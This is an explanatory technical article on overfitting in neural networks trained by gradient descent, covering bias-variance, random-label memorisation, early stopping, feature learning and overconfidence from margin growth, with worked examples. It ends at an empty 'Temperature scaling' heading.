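# Overfitting and model size in neural networks trained by gradient descent

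## Training, held-out data and the classical account of overfitting

Overfitting is a gap between how well a model fits its training examples and how well it predicts new ones. Statisticians encountered it in curve fitting, where a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through every measured point and still swing wildly between them. Neural networks often have many more adjustable parameters than training examples, so by the same reasoning they should overfit badly. Sometimes they do. A network trained long enough on a small dataset usually reaches a point where its predictions on new data get worse while its fit to the training data keeps improving. Yet very large networks often predict well even after fitting their training data exactly.

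### Parameters, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or a row of a table, into a prediction. Its behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters or weights. Model size is the number of parameters, and training is the search for good values for them.

The search uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. When the target is a quantity, the loss is usually squared error, $(y - f(x))^2$, where $y$ is the true value and $f(x)$ the prediction. When the target is a category, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. A probability of 0.9 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training loss is the average over all training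 examples.

Gradient descent lowers that average step by step. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, write the update as

$$\phi^{t+1} = \phi^{t} - \lambda \nabla_{\phi} R(\phi^{t})$$

where $\phi^t$ stands for all the parameters after $t$ steps, $R$ for the training loss and $\lambda$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Every parameter moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss, and then the computer works out the slopes again from the new position.

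Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step takes a lot of computation. Most practitioners instead use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a new small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. With 50,000 examples and minibatches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps. Training often runs for dozens or hundreds of epochs, so the network has many opportunities to fit details peculiar to each example.

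### Held-out data and two senses of overfitting

Gradient descent directly reduces the training loss, so a low training loss is weak evidence that the model has learned anything useful. Practitioners therefore split their data into three sets. They run gradient descent on the training set and use the validation set to choose the network size, learning rate and number of epochs. They use the test set only at the end, to estimate performance on new data.

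A separate test set is necessary because someone who tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the best validation score has partly selected for luck, so that score is too high. For this reason, Duarte and colleagues warn against ever using test data to make decisions about the model. Splitting a small dataset also makes the measured accuracy imprecise. An accuracy of 80% measured on 100 held-out examples has a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences people want to detect.

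People use "overfitting" to mean two things. One is a gap, where the model does better on training data than on test data. The other is harm, where test loss rises as training continues or as the model grows. A gap can open without harm. If training loss falls from 0.9 to 0 while test loss falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the gap grows from 0 to 0.5, but the model does better on test data than it did at the start.

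Label noise can produce a large gap between training and test error even in a model that predicts as well as possible. Label noise means labels that are wrong or random, either naturally or because an experimenter scrambled them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) considers data so noisy that even the best possible classifier gets a fraction $q$ of the labels wrong. A model that interpolates, meaning that it fits the training data exactly, has zero training error but a test error of at least $q$, so its gap is at least $q$ however much data there is. If $q$ is 10%, an interpolating model that predicts as well as possible still has a gap of 10 points. To find out whether overfitting has done damage, one has to look at the test loss.

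### Bias, variance and the U-shaped curve

The classical explanation of the damage starts from a thought experiment. Draw a training set, train a model on it, and record its prediction at some input $x$. Then do the same with a fresh training set from the same source, many times over. Averaged over all these draws, the squared error on a new observation $y$ at $x$ splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar y(x))^2\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\bar f(x)-\bar y(x)\big)^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

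Here $\hat f$ is the model from one training set, $\bar f$ is the average of the models from all training sets, and $\bar y(x)$ is the true mean of $y$ at $x$. Noise is the scatter of $y$ around its mean, which no model can remove. Bias is the distance between the average model and the true mean. Variance is how much the models from different training sets scatter around their average. The cross terms drop out because deviations from a mean average to zero and the noise in a new observation is independent of the training set. The exact sum holds only for squared error, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out. The error rate in classification has no equally clean split.

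*Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) applied this formula to neural networks and illustrated it with a one-dimensional example. Take 100 noisy measurements of an unknown curve, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. One estimator connects the measured points. At those points it has no bias, because the noise averages out over repeated datasets, but it reproduces all the noise in each dataset, so its variance is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The noise in a new measurement at the same point adds another 0.04, so the expected squared error is 0.08, twice the unavoidable minimum. The opposite extreme is to ignore the data and choose a fixed curve in advance. This has zero variance but a large bias, unless the guess was very good. Sensible estimators smooth the data, which gives them a bias and variance between these extremes.

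Geman and colleagues applied the same reasoning to model size. Adding hidden units, which are a network's intermediate computing elements, adds parameters. A network with one hidden unit can represent few functions, so it is likely to be biased, while a network with very many can interpolate, so it risks high variance. They wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". As model size increases, bias falls and variance rises, and their sum forms a U-shaped curve. The best model is at the bottom of the curve, and every larger model overfits in the harmful sense. This became textbook advice. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, quotes a standard statistics text which warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

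The formula is an identity that holds for any model, so it doesn't imply a U-shaped curve. The claim that variance must rise as networks grow needs separate evidence.

The original evidence for the classical account was mixed. Geman and colleagues trained networks on artificial data, with two classes on either side of a sine curve, using 100 independent training sets of 100 points each. The network with 15 hidden units did best when the classes were cleanly separated, but a network with one hidden unit did best when the boundary was blurred, as the classical account predicts. They also trained networks on handwritten digits with a fifth of the pixels flipped, using 200 examples at a time. In that experiment, variance dipped in the largest networks instead of rising. Geman and colleagues attributed this to convergence issues, and perhaps to their decision to stop training each network at its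 best point. Because of that decision, the networks differed in training time as well as in size, which makes the result harder to interpret.

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, re-examined those plots, judged that they did not support the claim, and measured again. They resampled the training data 50 times and trained a network with one hidden layer on each version, continuing long after it had fitted every training example. Bias and variance both fell as the hidden layer got wider, even with only 100 training examples, where the classical account should have been at its strongest. The variance due to random starting weights shrank with width, while the variance due to the choice of training examples rose slowly and then levelled off.

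In the 100-example case, Neal and colleagues had to tune the learning rate separately for each width, and with a single fixed rate the bias did not fall steadily. Increasing depth also gave a different trend from increasing width. Still, the results show that the rise in test error on the right-hand side of the U does not occur in all neural networks.

### The random-label experiment

Learning theory gave a separate reason to count parameters. Its central quantity is capacity, which is roughly how flexibly a family of functions can fit arbitrary labels on a set of examples. If capacity is small compared with the number of examples, then with high probability training error is close to true error for every function in the family at once, including whichever one training picks. A neural network's capacity grows with its number of weights, so the theory gives no useful guarantee for a network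 with millions of weights and only thousands of examples.

The classical theory could still hold if gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions that a big network can represent, so that the network's effective capacity is low. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "airplane", and the labels no longer had any relation to the images. They then trained standard image networks on this data with the same settings as on the real data. If effective capacity were low, training should have stalled.

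It did not stall. The table gives their results without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways to reduce overfitting. All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
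| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

These networks have between 24 and 35 parameters per training image. Trained on random labels, they memorised essentially all of them and scored 10% on the test set, which is chance level. Trained on the true labels, the same networks did far better than chance on the test set, and the small Inception network got about 86% right. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer.

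Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet with random labels. The training set has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and the network fitted 95.20% of the labels. In another experiment, they randomised an increasing share of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while test error rose steadily towards 90%. So a network can learn the remaining signal and memorise the noise in the same training run.

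Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can fit any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. The construction uses $d$ weights to project the inputs onto a line so that every example lands at a different point. It places the threshold of one hidden unit just before each example, and each unit outputs zero to the left of its threshold and rises to the right of it. The first example then activates only the first unit, the second example only the first two, and so on, so the output weights can be set one after another, each to fit the next example. For their version of CIFAR-10, with 2,352 numbers per image, the construction needs 102,352 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table.

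The number of parameters in a network does not depend on the labels, and neither does any other measure of capacity based only on the architecture. Such measures therefore cannot explain why a network reaches 86% test accuracy when trained on the true labels and 10% when trained on random ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) extend this argument in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a later version of the paper. They reject any measure of generalisation that has the same value on natural and randomised data.

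Researchers dispute how much else the experiment overturned. Wilson argues that it required no rethinking. A Gaussian process, an older statistical model that can be equivalent to a network with infinitely many parameters, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result. It fits altered labels perfectly, still predicts reasonably well, and gets steadily worse as more labels are altered. On this view, generalisation depends on which functions a model favours among those that fit the data, and theories that account for this have existed for decades. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that no classical theorem has turned out false. The theorems guarantee good generalisation when capacity is low, but do not determine what happens when it is high.

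The two sides agree about parameter counting, though, which Wilson calls "a poor proxy for model complexity". Sterkenburg and colleagues repeat an old example that makes the same point without a neural network. The family of curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ has one parameter but infinite capacity, because increasing $\alpha$ can make the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on a suitably placed set of points, however large the set.

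Model size can still affect harmful overfitting, and so can training time. Geman and colleagues varied both in 1992. On the noisy digits, a network with only four hidden units reached its lowest test error after about 100 steps of gradient descent, then got worse even as its fit to the training data kept improving. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar decline on ImageNet with the true labels and no explicit defences against overfitting, where test accuracy peaked at 63.16% and ended at 59.80%. They saw no such decline on CIFAR-10. Increasing either size or training time can take a network from being unable to fit its training data exactly to being just able to. Around that point, test error sometimes rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

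## How test loss falls and then rises within one training run

Linear regression is the simplest model in which test loss can fall and then rise during a single run of gradient descent. Its training has an exact solution, which shows why the loss rises. Gradient descent fits some parts of the data much faster than others, and noise causes the most error in the parts it fits most slowly.

### Least squares, one direction at a time

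Suppose each of $n$ training examples has an input $x$, which is a list of numbers with mean zero, and a target $y$, which is a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The model predicts $w \cdot x$. Its weights $w$ all start at zero, and gradient descent lowers half the mean squared training error (the half cancels a factor of 2 in the gradient).

Inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a weighted combination of the input columns. In a table of houses, floor area and number of rooms tend to go up together. The data therefore spread widely along "more area and more rooms" and only a little along "more rooms in the same area". For any training set, one can find perpendicular directions along which the training inputs are uncorrelated. Let $L$ be the sample variance along one of them, meaning the average squared input in that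 direction over the training examples. In these coordinates each weight follows its own equation:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = L\,(\hat w - w), \qquad w(0) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(t) = \hat w\,(1 - e^{-Lt})$$

Here $\hat w$ is the value that fits the training data best, and $t$ is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. When the steps are small, gradient descent has gone a fraction of about $1 - e^{-Lt}$ of the way to $\hat w$ by time $t$. It has gone 95% of the way by $t = 3$ if $L = 1$, but only by $t = 300$ if $L = 0.01$.

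Noise moves $\hat w$ away from the true coefficient $b$. Averaged over the noise, $\hat w$ equals $b$, and its variance is $v = \sigma^2/(nL)$. The variance is large when $L$ is small, because reproducing a given amount of noise takes a large weight on an input that hardly varies. So $\hat w$ is least reliable in the weak directions, which gradient descent also reaches last.

On new data, an error in the weight costs the square of that error times $s$, the true variance of the input along that direction. The excess test error, meaning the part above the unavoidable $\sigma^2$, is then

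$$s\,b^2 e^{-2Lt} \;+\; s\,v\,(1 - e^{-Lt})^2$$

for each direction. If the inputs are also uncorrelated along these directions in the whole population, the total is the sum over directions. The first term is signal that the model has not learned yet, and it shrinks with training. The second term is noise that the model has already fitted, and it grows.

To find the best time to stop for one direction, write $q = e^{-Lt}$ and set the derivative of $b^2q^2 + v(1-q)^2$ to zero. This gives $q = v/(b^2+v)$, or

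$$t^* = \frac{1}{L}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{b^2}{v}\right)$$

At that time the weight is $\hat w$ multiplied by $b^2/(b^2+v)$, the same shrinkage that ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights, gives at its best setting. The excess error is then $s\,b^2v/(b^2+v)$, which is smaller than both $s\,b^2$, the error with no training, and $s\,v$, the error after unlimited training. So in every direction with some signal and some noise, test error first falls and later rises. The best stopping time differs between directions, but stopping a training run stops all of them at once.

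### A worked example

Let $\sigma^2/n = 0.05$ and take two directions. The first is strong, with $s = 1$, $L = 1$ and $b = 1$, so the fitted coefficient has variance $v = 0.05$. The second is weak, with $s = 0.1$, $L = 0.01$ and $b = 0.3$, so $v = 5$, which is more than 50 times the squared true coefficient, $b^2 = 0.09$.

| Training time $t$ | Excess error, strong direction | Excess error, weak direction | Total |
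|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 1.009 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.009 | 0.164 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.009 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 0.062 |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.039 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.201 | 0.251 |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.451 | 0.501 |
| no limit | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.550 |

Test loss is lowest at about $t = 3$, when the model has learned nearly all of the strong direction and almost nothing of the weak one. After that the strong direction barely changes, and learning the weak one slowly adds almost half a unit of error. The final model is still better than the untrained one, but its excess error is nearly ten times the minimum.

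The rise in test loss is hard to detect from the training loss, which keeps falling slowly for a long time. On average, fitting the weak direction lowers the mean squared training error by $L(b^2+v) = 0.051$ but raises the test error by 0.49.

Gradient descent fits the strong direction first, which helps here because the signal is in that direction. If the weak direction's true coefficient were 3 instead of 0.3, its best stopping time would be about 103 instead of about 2. Stopping at $t = 3$ would then leave an excess error of 0.85 in that direction, compared with a best possible error of 0.32. Whether real data resemble the first case more than the second is an empirical question.

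### Why few examples make the rise worse

A fully fitted direction contributes $s\,v = (s/L)\,\sigma^2/n$ to the excess error. If the sample variance $L$ equals the true variance $s$, this is $\sigma^2/n$, whether the direction is strong or weak. In the example the weak direction had $s = 0.1$ and $L = 0.01$, so it contributed ten times that much. With $L = 0.1$ the total excess error would have ended at 0.10 instead of 0.55.

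Small samples produce mismatches like this. By chance, a few of the many possible combinations of inputs hardly vary in the training set, although they vary as much as any other in new data. With more examples, the sample variances move closer to the true ones. With fewer examples than inputs, some directions have no variation in the sample, so $L = 0$ and gradient descent never changes the weight along them.

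Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, analyzed random Gaussian inputs with the same true variance in every direction. They let the numbers of parameters and examples grow together, with a fixed ratio $\alpha$ of examples to parameters. If the true variance is 1, random matrix theory puts the non-zero sample variances between $(1 - 1/\sqrt{\alpha})^2$ and $(1 + 1/\sqrt{\alpha})^2$. When $\alpha < 1$, a fraction $1 - \alpha$ of the directions have a sample variance of exactly zero.

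The table below shows errors calculated from their formulas, with a noise variance of 0.2 and true weights of variance 1. The untrained model has an error of 1.2, including noise. The column of lowest errors shows the best that any method can do in this setting. Advani and Saxe found that gradient descent from zero weights, stopped at the right time, came within 3% of those errors.

| Examples per parameter | Non-zero sample variances | Lowest reachable error | Error after unlimited training |
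|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 to 17 | 1.118 | 1.122 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 to 5.8 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0.558 | grows without limit |
| 2 | 0.086 to 2.9 | 0.348 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 1.7 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

The rise in test loss is small when examples are either plentiful or very scarce. When they are very scarce, the directions that could do harm have a sample variance of exactly zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights along them. The model still performs poorly, but mainly because it lacks data. The rise is very large when the number of examples equals the number of parameters, because some sample variances are then arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it. The same mechanism produces the peak in test error as model size varies.

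If the weights start at random values instead of zero, their values along the directions that training doesn't change add error on new data, however long training runs. Small initial weights therefore matter when there are more parameters than examples, but their effect disappears after long training when there are more examples than parameters.

In the linear analysis, the time needed to memorise the training data grows only with the logarithm of the noise variance. This fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that networks took only a small constant factor longer to learn random labels. The analysis also shows that the rise in test loss depends on reusing the same examples. If every step used fresh examples, each step would follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the test error, and overtraining could not occur.

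Advani and Saxe then tested how much of this holds in networks with hidden units. In a network of several linear layers with small initial weights, one shared multiplier sets the learning speed for all directions. The multiplier starts near zero, so training begins with a plateau, but the network still learns the weaker directions later. For nonlinear networks, they generated 300 noisy examples from a random "teacher" network with 15 inputs and 30 hidden units, and trained "student" networks with between 1 and 16,326 hidden units on them. At first they trained only the output weights. The damage from overtraining peaked when the student had about 300 hidden units, which gave it about as many trainable weights as examples. The largest student did best when training stopped at the best moment, but with very long training the best student had only about 60 hidden units.

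When they trained both layers, the peak moved to the size at which the total number of weights equals the number of examples, about 19 hidden units here. Error at the peak levelled off at a high value instead of growing without limit. They saw a weaker form of the same pattern on 1,024 real images of handwritten sevens and nines, where they trained for only 5,000 epochs, compared with at least 75,000 in the artificial tasks.

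### Patterns before noise in image classifiers

In linear regression, gradient descent first learns the directions with large sample variance. Deep networks have no equally precise equivalent, so whether they learn the useful part of real data first has to be tested by experiment. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) provided early evidence that they do. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 after replacing between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted much of the training set, then fell as they fitted the wrong labels.

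In a second experiment, Arpit and colleagues trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and counted how often each example was classified correctly. With real data, many examples were classified correctly almost every time and others incorrectly almost every time. When they replaced the inputs with random noise, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. If the network simply memorised examples one by one, they would all be about equally hard to learn, so the result suggests that the easy examples share patterns with many others.

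They also measured how complicated the learned function was, using the share of validation images for which a tiny change to the pixels changed the predicted class. This share rose during training, and it rose greatly as the networks moved from learning the real patterns to fitting the random labels. It is only a proxy for complexity, but together with the accuracy curves it supports the view that the networks learned simpler functions first.

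The same work found that, contrary to the classical account, larger networks reached better validation accuracy than smaller ones on digits with part of the data replaced by noise. Arpit and colleagues suggested that a larger network can fit the noisy examples without disturbing what it has learned from the real ones. But they found no relationship between size and validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, so the effect is not general. Liu and colleagues (2020) later also observed two phases, with classifiers first predicting the true labels well and then losing accuracy as they memorised the wrong ones, according to the summary in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024).

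### Feature learning and overfitting on separate timescales

The linear solution leaves out feature learning. In linear regression, the data fix the directions before training starts, but a network with hidden units builds its own features, which are the combinations of inputs its hidden units respond to. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *A Dynamical Theory of Overfitting and Generalization in Large Two-Layer Networks*, worked out when such a network learns features and when it overfits.

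Their network has one hidden layer with $m$ units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\, g(w_i \cdot x)$$

The function $g$ is a fixed nonlinearity. Each first-layer weight vector $w_i$ always has length 1, so training changes only its direction, while the second-layer weights $a_i$ can grow freely. The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a curve $\varphi(u \cdot x)$ plus noise, where $u$ is a single hidden direction. To predict more than the linear trend of the curve, the network must turn its first-layer weights towards $u$, which is called feature learning here.

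The theory is for full-batch gradient descent in very small steps, with no weight decay. All the $a_i$ start at the same value, which does not depend on the width, and the $w_i$ start in random directions. The target has some linear trend. The width $m$, input dimension $d$ and number of examples $n = \alpha m d$ are all large, with $\alpha$ fixed. Since the network has about $md$ parameters, $\alpha$ is roughly the number of examples per parameter. So in this theory, doubling the width also doubles the number of examples.

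Montanari and Urbani find three regimes:

| Training time | Training and test error | Average second-layer weight |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Both fall together, with almost no gap, as the first layer turns towards $u$ | Stays of order 1 |
| Between 1 and $m$ | Training error falls slowly, test error stays roughly constant, the gap remains small | Grows, but stays well below $\sqrt m$ |
| Order $m$ and later | Training error goes to zero, test error rises | Reaches order $\sqrt m$ |

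The delay occurs because the second-layer weights need time to grow. An older theorem by Peter Bartlett bounds how well a network of this kind can fit pure noise, and the bound is proportional to the average size of the second-layer weights times $\sqrt{d/n}$. So to fit noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the average size must reach at least the order of $\sigma\sqrt{n/d}$, which equals $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha m}$. The weights start at order 1, so in a wide network they must grow by a large factor before the network can fit the noise, whatever its first layer does.

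According to the calculation, the second-layer weights change slowly and the rest of the network adjusts quickly, so at any moment the rest of the network has nearly reached the state it would settle into if those weights stayed fixed at their current size. In simulations on pure noise with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the second-layer weights hardly moved until a time that increased with width. Training error began to fall towards zero at about the same time. When Montanari and Urbani divided time by $m$ and the weights by $\sqrt m$, the curves for different widths approximately coincided.

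In the third regime the network also loses features that it had learned, which they call feature unlearning. The alignment $R$ between the first-layer weights and $u$ drops to order $1/\sqrt m$. Averaged over many hidden units, the linear part of the network's output is proportional to $aR$ and the quadratic part to $aR^2$, with higher powers of $R$ for more complicated parts. If $a$ is of order $\sqrt m$ and $R$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, then $aR$ is still of order 1 but $aR^2$ is close to zero, so the network keeps the linear part and loses the quadratic part. In one of their examples, with noise of standard deviation 0.3 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the formulas give a test error at the end of training about three times its level after feature learning. In this model, test loss rises late in training because the network fits noise and also loses signal it had learned.

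The initial size of the second-layer weights determines whether the network learns features. If they start at order $\sqrt m$, the network quickly finds the best linear approximation to the target. Its first-layer weights then move substantially, but at right angles to $u$, so test error does not improve. The network never goes through the phase of low test error that early stopping would preserve.

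Feature unlearning can happen without overfitting. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) studied a similar network trained on a fresh batch of examples at each step, so it could not memorise a fixed training set. They still found that the first layer can align with $u$ and later lose that alignment. Whether this occurs depends on the strength of the target's main nonlinear term, and larger initial second-layer weights make it less severe. In the very wide limit, their equations follow the slope of the expected test loss, so the test loss keeps falling while the features disappear. The first layer loses alignment as the second-layer weights grow because this combined change lowers the loss.

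### How far the prediction reaches

Montanari and Urbani proved only part of their account. They showed that, under their assumptions, the gap between training and test error stays small as long as training time is much shorter than $m^{1/4}$, so overfitting comes later in wider networks. But $m^{1/4}$ is much smaller than $m$, and for a width of 10,000 it is only 10. Their claim that overfitting starts at a time proportional to $m$ comes from dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the full network with equations for a few averages. These equations are exact for a simplified Gaussian version of the problem. Simulations of networks with 200 inputs agree well with the equations, though Montanari and Urbani note that their numerical solutions cannot settle every detail of the scaling in the last regime.

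The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so the testable prediction is about the ratio of two times. The time at which overfitting begins, divided by the time at which feature learning occurs, should be proportional to the network's width.

With other targets, the network can overfit before it learns features. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) includes a case where the network does nothing but overfit at times of order 1. It learns features only at times of order $\log d$, which is how long it takes to escape a flat region of the loss near its starting point. Test error then improves late in training, after the network has already fitted much of its data, a pattern called grokking. In simulations, this happened when the number of examples was moderately above the minimum for learning the features. With far more examples, learning was fast and the gap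 between training and test error was negligible. In the grokking case, stopping when test loss first rises would end training before the network learns the features.

IPhT, the institute where Urbani works, summarises the finding in *A scenario for learning in overparametrized neural networks* (2025) as bigger models having a larger separation between the two timescales. That holds when the dataset grows with the model. Widening the network on a fixed small dataset leaves $n/d$ unchanged, so the average second-layer weight needed to fit the noise also stays the same, and the argument that overfitting starts later no longer applies. Advani and Saxe's experiment with 300 fixed examples is more relevant to that case. In it, widening the network beyond the point where it could just fit the data reduced the damage from overtraining, at least for networks with small initial weights.

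## Why test loss can rise while test accuracy holds

In classification, test loss can rise while accuracy stays the same or even improves, because the loss also depends on how confident the network is in each answer. Gradient descent keeps raising that confidence after the network classifies every training example correctly.

### Cross-entropy and margins

To sort an input into one of $K$ classes, a network computes $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. For an example whose correct class is $y$, the cross-entropy loss is then

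$$\ell = -\ln p_y = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Big)$$

The loss therefore depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the other classes' scores. The smallest of these gaps is the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. With two classes there is only one gap, $m$, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ and the probability on the correct class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

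Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, but the loss also depends on their size. Suppose a network classifies every training example correctly. Doubling all the weights in its last layer doubles every score and therefore every margin, which lowers the training loss without changing any predictions. With two classes, an example with a margin of 2 has a loss of 0.127, and at a margin of 4 the loss is 0.018. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite set of weights minimises it. In linear regression the weights settle at the best fit, but here they can keep growing for as long as training continues.

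### The direction and speed of weight growth

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how the weights grow in a linear classifier with two classes. The score is $w \cdot x$. To simplify the notation, reverse the sign of every input in the negative class, so that the margin of example $n$ is $w \cdot x_n$. The theorem requires linearly separable training data, meaning that some $w$ gives every example a positive margin. It also requires a smooth loss that decreases towards zero like $e^{-m}$ at large margins, as the logistic loss does. Then, from any starting weights and with any learning rate below a limit that depends on the data, the weights after $t$ steps are

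$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n$$

The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin separator. An example's distance from the decision boundary is its margin divided by the length of $w$, so the shortest $w$ that gives every example a margin of at least 1 also puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ grows no faster than $\ln \ln t$ and stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of $w$ therefore grows like $\ln t$, and its direction converges to that of $\hat w$.

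The weights grow logarithmically because the gradient steps shrink as the loss falls. With a single training example at $x = 1$ and a large weight $w$, the slope of the loss is about $-e^{-w}$, so $dw/dt \approx e^{-w}$ and $w \approx \ln t$. With many examples, each contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is its margin. An example with a margin of 20 contributes about 22,000 times less than one with a margin of 10, so the examples closest to the boundary end up determining its direction.

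Training loss falls like $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the distance between the weight vector's direction and the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\ln t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the training loss falls about a thousandfold, while the distance only halves. Soudry and colleagues suggest this as one reason why training long after the training error has reached zero can still improve a classifier.

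The same growth in the weights raises the test loss. The maximum-margin separator classifies every training example correctly but usually misclassifies some new ones. The margin of such an example is about $-c \ln t$ for some positive $c$, so its loss grows like $c \ln t$. Soudry and colleagues proved that if the separator misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to $\ln t$. They attribute this increase to the growing length of the weight vector rather than to a worsening model.

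### A worked example

Take two classes and a test error of 10%, and let every margin have the same size $m$, positive for the 90% of correct answers and negative for the rest. The average test loss is

$$0.9 \ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1 \ln(1+e^{m}) = \ln(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,m$$

| Margin size | Probability on the chosen class | Loss from correct answers | Loss from wrong answers | Test loss | Test accuracy |
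|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.282 | 0.131 | 0.413 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.095 | 0.231 | 0.325 | 90% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.006 | 0.501 | 0.507 | 90% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 90% |

The test loss is lowest at the margin $m = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, where $1/(1+e^m) = 0.1$ and the model's confidence is 90%, the same as its accuracy. Beyond this margin, the loss from the wrong answers grows faster than the loss from the correct ones shrinks, so the total rises, slowly at first and then by nearly 0.1 for each extra unit at large margins. Even a better classifier can have a higher loss. If the error fell to 8% while the margins grew to 5, the test loss would be 0.407, compared with 0.325 at the minimum.

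### Overconfidence in deep networks

The theorem extends to deep networks only in restricted cases, such as when gradient descent trains only one layer. But Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, training error fell from 4% to zero and the length of the last layer's weight vector grew from 13.6 to 27.5. Validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

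Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the effect across many networks. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence should be correct. They sorted test predictions into 15 bins by confidence and found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions per bin, is the expected calibration error. In the worked example it would be 9.3 percentage points at a margin of 5.

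On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had a test error of 27.8% and a calibration error of 16.5%. An old five-layer design had a higher test error, 44.9%, but a calibration error of only 4.9%. Guo and colleagues also varied the depth and width of networks on CIFAR-100, and found that larger networks tended to make fewer errors but were much more overconfident. They pointed out that a larger network can push its training loss lower by raising its confidence, but they did not claim that size caused the overconfidence.

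They also tracked test loss and test error through one training run of a 110-layer network. Both dropped sharply after the learning rate was cut at epoch 250. Test loss then climbed for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) links this kind of rise to misclassified test images, on which the network's probabilities become more concentrated as its weights grow, as the worked example would predict. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, whose results on downstream tasks can keep improving after validation loss starts to rise.

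### Temperature scaling

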